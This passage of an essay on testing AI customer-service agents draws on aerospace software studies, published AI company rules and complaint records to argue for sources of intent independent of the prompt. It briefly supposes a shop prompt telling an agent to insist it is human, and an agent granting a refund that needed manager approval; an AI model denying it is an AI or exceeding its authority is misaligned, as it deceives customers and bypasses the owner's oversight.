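The first and third reasons look the same in the code, which in both cases does something that no requirement mentions. Only somebody who knows what the software is for can decide whether to keep it. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski likewise treats unused code as a sign that the requirements are incomplete or that the code does more than they specify. A hurried developer might write a requirement that describes the code and add a test. This would complete the coverage, but the new requirement would be a specification derived from the code.

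DO-178C also requires many checks on the most critical software to be done independently, by someone other than the developer. A second reader may notice that the developer misread a requirement. But if the requirement itself is wrong, both will work from the same mistake.

Coverage can't reveal missing code. Rapita Systems acknowledges this limit when it says that coverage shows the requirements to be complete "with respect to the code". If the builders forgot the shop's 30-day return period and the written policy omits it too, there will be no unused code to investigate.

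The method needs some adapting for agents because a language model has no separate piece of code for each refund rule. A tester could instead write tests from the shop's policy and note which rules in the prompt they exercise. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to offer a voucher to anyone who threatens a bad review, and no test exercises that rule because the policy doesn't mention vouchers. The owner can then say whether the policy is incomplete or the rule doesn't belong in the prompt.

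### Errors on Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human error that caused it, and the weakness in the development process that led to the human error.

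Functions that were present but did not follow their requirements accounted for 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's. Other faults involved a missing operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Another group nearly always involved a wrong value in a condition or limit, which is also the fault in the shop's prompt. Of the faults in this last group, 73% were safety-related.

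The most common human error behind all three groups was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved missing requirements. When one part of a system passed wrong data to another, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams rather than within one. The person who misheard the owner's refund limit made a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

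These percentages cover only errors that testing had already caught, on two spacecraft from decades ago. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a newer study by Prokop, covers 55 incidents of software failing in use from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. In 85% of the incidents the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a tester who waited for a crash would have missed most of them. Prokop remarks that the software arguably performed exactly as programmed in every case.

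In 40% of the incidents, additional code could have averted the problem. Prokop asks how anyone could discover that code is missing by testing software only against its requirements or its existing code. The requirements and the code may both omit the same case. For example, when F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific in 2007, their software had trouble with the international date line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a test under realistic flight conditions would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

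The 40% figure is a judgement made in hindsight about incidents that left good records, so it is not an estimate for software in general. It is still evidence against relying on written requirements alone. Prokop also concludes that backup software should start from different requirements, because separate programs written to the same requirements will lack the same things. The same reasoning applies to any second source of intent.

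### Rules that AI companies publish

The companies that make language models publish rules for them, and some of these rules limit what a business may put in a system prompt. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows businesses to adjust and restrict what Claude does, but not to turn Claude against the people it talks to. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own highest rules first, then those of the developer who builds an agent, then the user's.

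A tester can therefore judge a prompt by these documents. Suppose the shop's prompt names the agent Anna and tells it to insist that it is a human employee. A specification derived from that prompt would fail an agent that admitted to being an AI. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may go by another name but should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The instruction is a fault by that standard, even if the owner likes it.

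The shop's builders did not write either document, so both are independent of the prompt. They are much less useful for the shop's own rules. They would not show whether the refund limit should be 100 euros or 1,000, since a business can legitimately choose either. General wording also leaves room for interpretation, as the disagreements among OpenAI's models over its published rules showed.

The same circularity can arise when the company that made the model, rather than the shop, tests it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the document, like a system prompt, both shapes the model and serves as the standard for judging it. If the wishes of the company's decision-makers reach the model only through the document, testing the model against it is circular in the same way as testing an agent against a specification derived from its prompt. A pass gives someone who has read the document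 no further evidence that its rules are right. If it contains a bad rule about medical advice, for example, a well-trained model will follow that rule and pass.

In practice, models learn from other text and from people's judgements of their answers as well as from the document. Tests taken from the document are still worth running because training often fails to produce what the document describes. Like tests taken from a prompt, they find these execution faults. To find out whether a rule is right, the company needs evidence from outside the document, such as the law, the experience of doctors or the objections of people the rule affects.

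Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for most of its rules, which gives a critic more to argue with than a bare list would, and Anthropic expects parts of it to look wrong in hindsight. It also asks Claude to put a high priority on not undermining human oversight, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. People would then need to be able to correct the model without relying on its own judgement of whether it needs correcting.

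### Complaints and incidents

People notice some faults only because the software surprises them. For *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski read anomaly reports, which spacecraft staff filed whenever software did something they had not expected. They read 326 reports from testing two Mars rovers and 189 of the most critical reports from seven other spacecraft after launch. In 65 of the first group and 25 of the second, people had discovered a new requirement or found that they had misunderstood an existing one.

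| What people discovered | How they dealt with it | In testing | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | Changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| Requirements that interacted unexpectedly | Changed the operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding | Corrected the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding | Changed nothing | 22 | 4 |

After one spacecraft launched, debris temporarily blinded it and made its position hard to determine. Nobody had written a rule for that, and the engineers added one afterwards. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, by the same two researchers, argues that people can't settle the requirements for a complicated system before building it.

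The last two rows of the table show why a complaint shouldn't be assumed correct. In 34 of the 90 reports, the software had worked as it should and the people were mistaken. Lutz and Mikulski still found these reports valuable. For example, one operator was confused because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it, and the next operator could easily make the same mistake with worse results. A shop that gets ten complaints about a rule its agent applies correctly may not need to change the rule, but it should probably explain it better.

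Complaints are independent of the prompt because customers have never read it. Moffatt knew nothing about how Air Canada's chatbot worked, and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Complaints can easily lose that independence. If the shop's support staff look up the correct rule in the agent's prompt, they will close a justified complaint by saying the agent did what it was supposed to do. The same will happen if the shop has the agent sort complaints about itself. A complaint record is most useful when it contains what the customer asked, what the agent did and what the customer had expected, before anyone adds a verdict.

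The evidence also comes only after the harm. Moffatt had already paid for the flights, and seven of Prokop's 55 incidents involved deaths. For an agent that can do serious harm, waiting for complaints would be a poor substitute for asking people beforehand.

People are more likely to report some kinds of mistake than others. Suppose a customer has a 20% chance of complaining if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but a 1% chance of mentioning it if the agent wrongly grants one. After ten mistakes of each kind, the chance that the shop has heard nothing is 0.8¹⁰ (about 11%) for the refusals and 0.99¹⁰ (about 90%) for the refunds. The customer with the lamp was happy to get 400 euros back at once and will not write in about it. The shop is more likely to find that payment in its accounts, if whoever checks them knows that a manager should have approved it.
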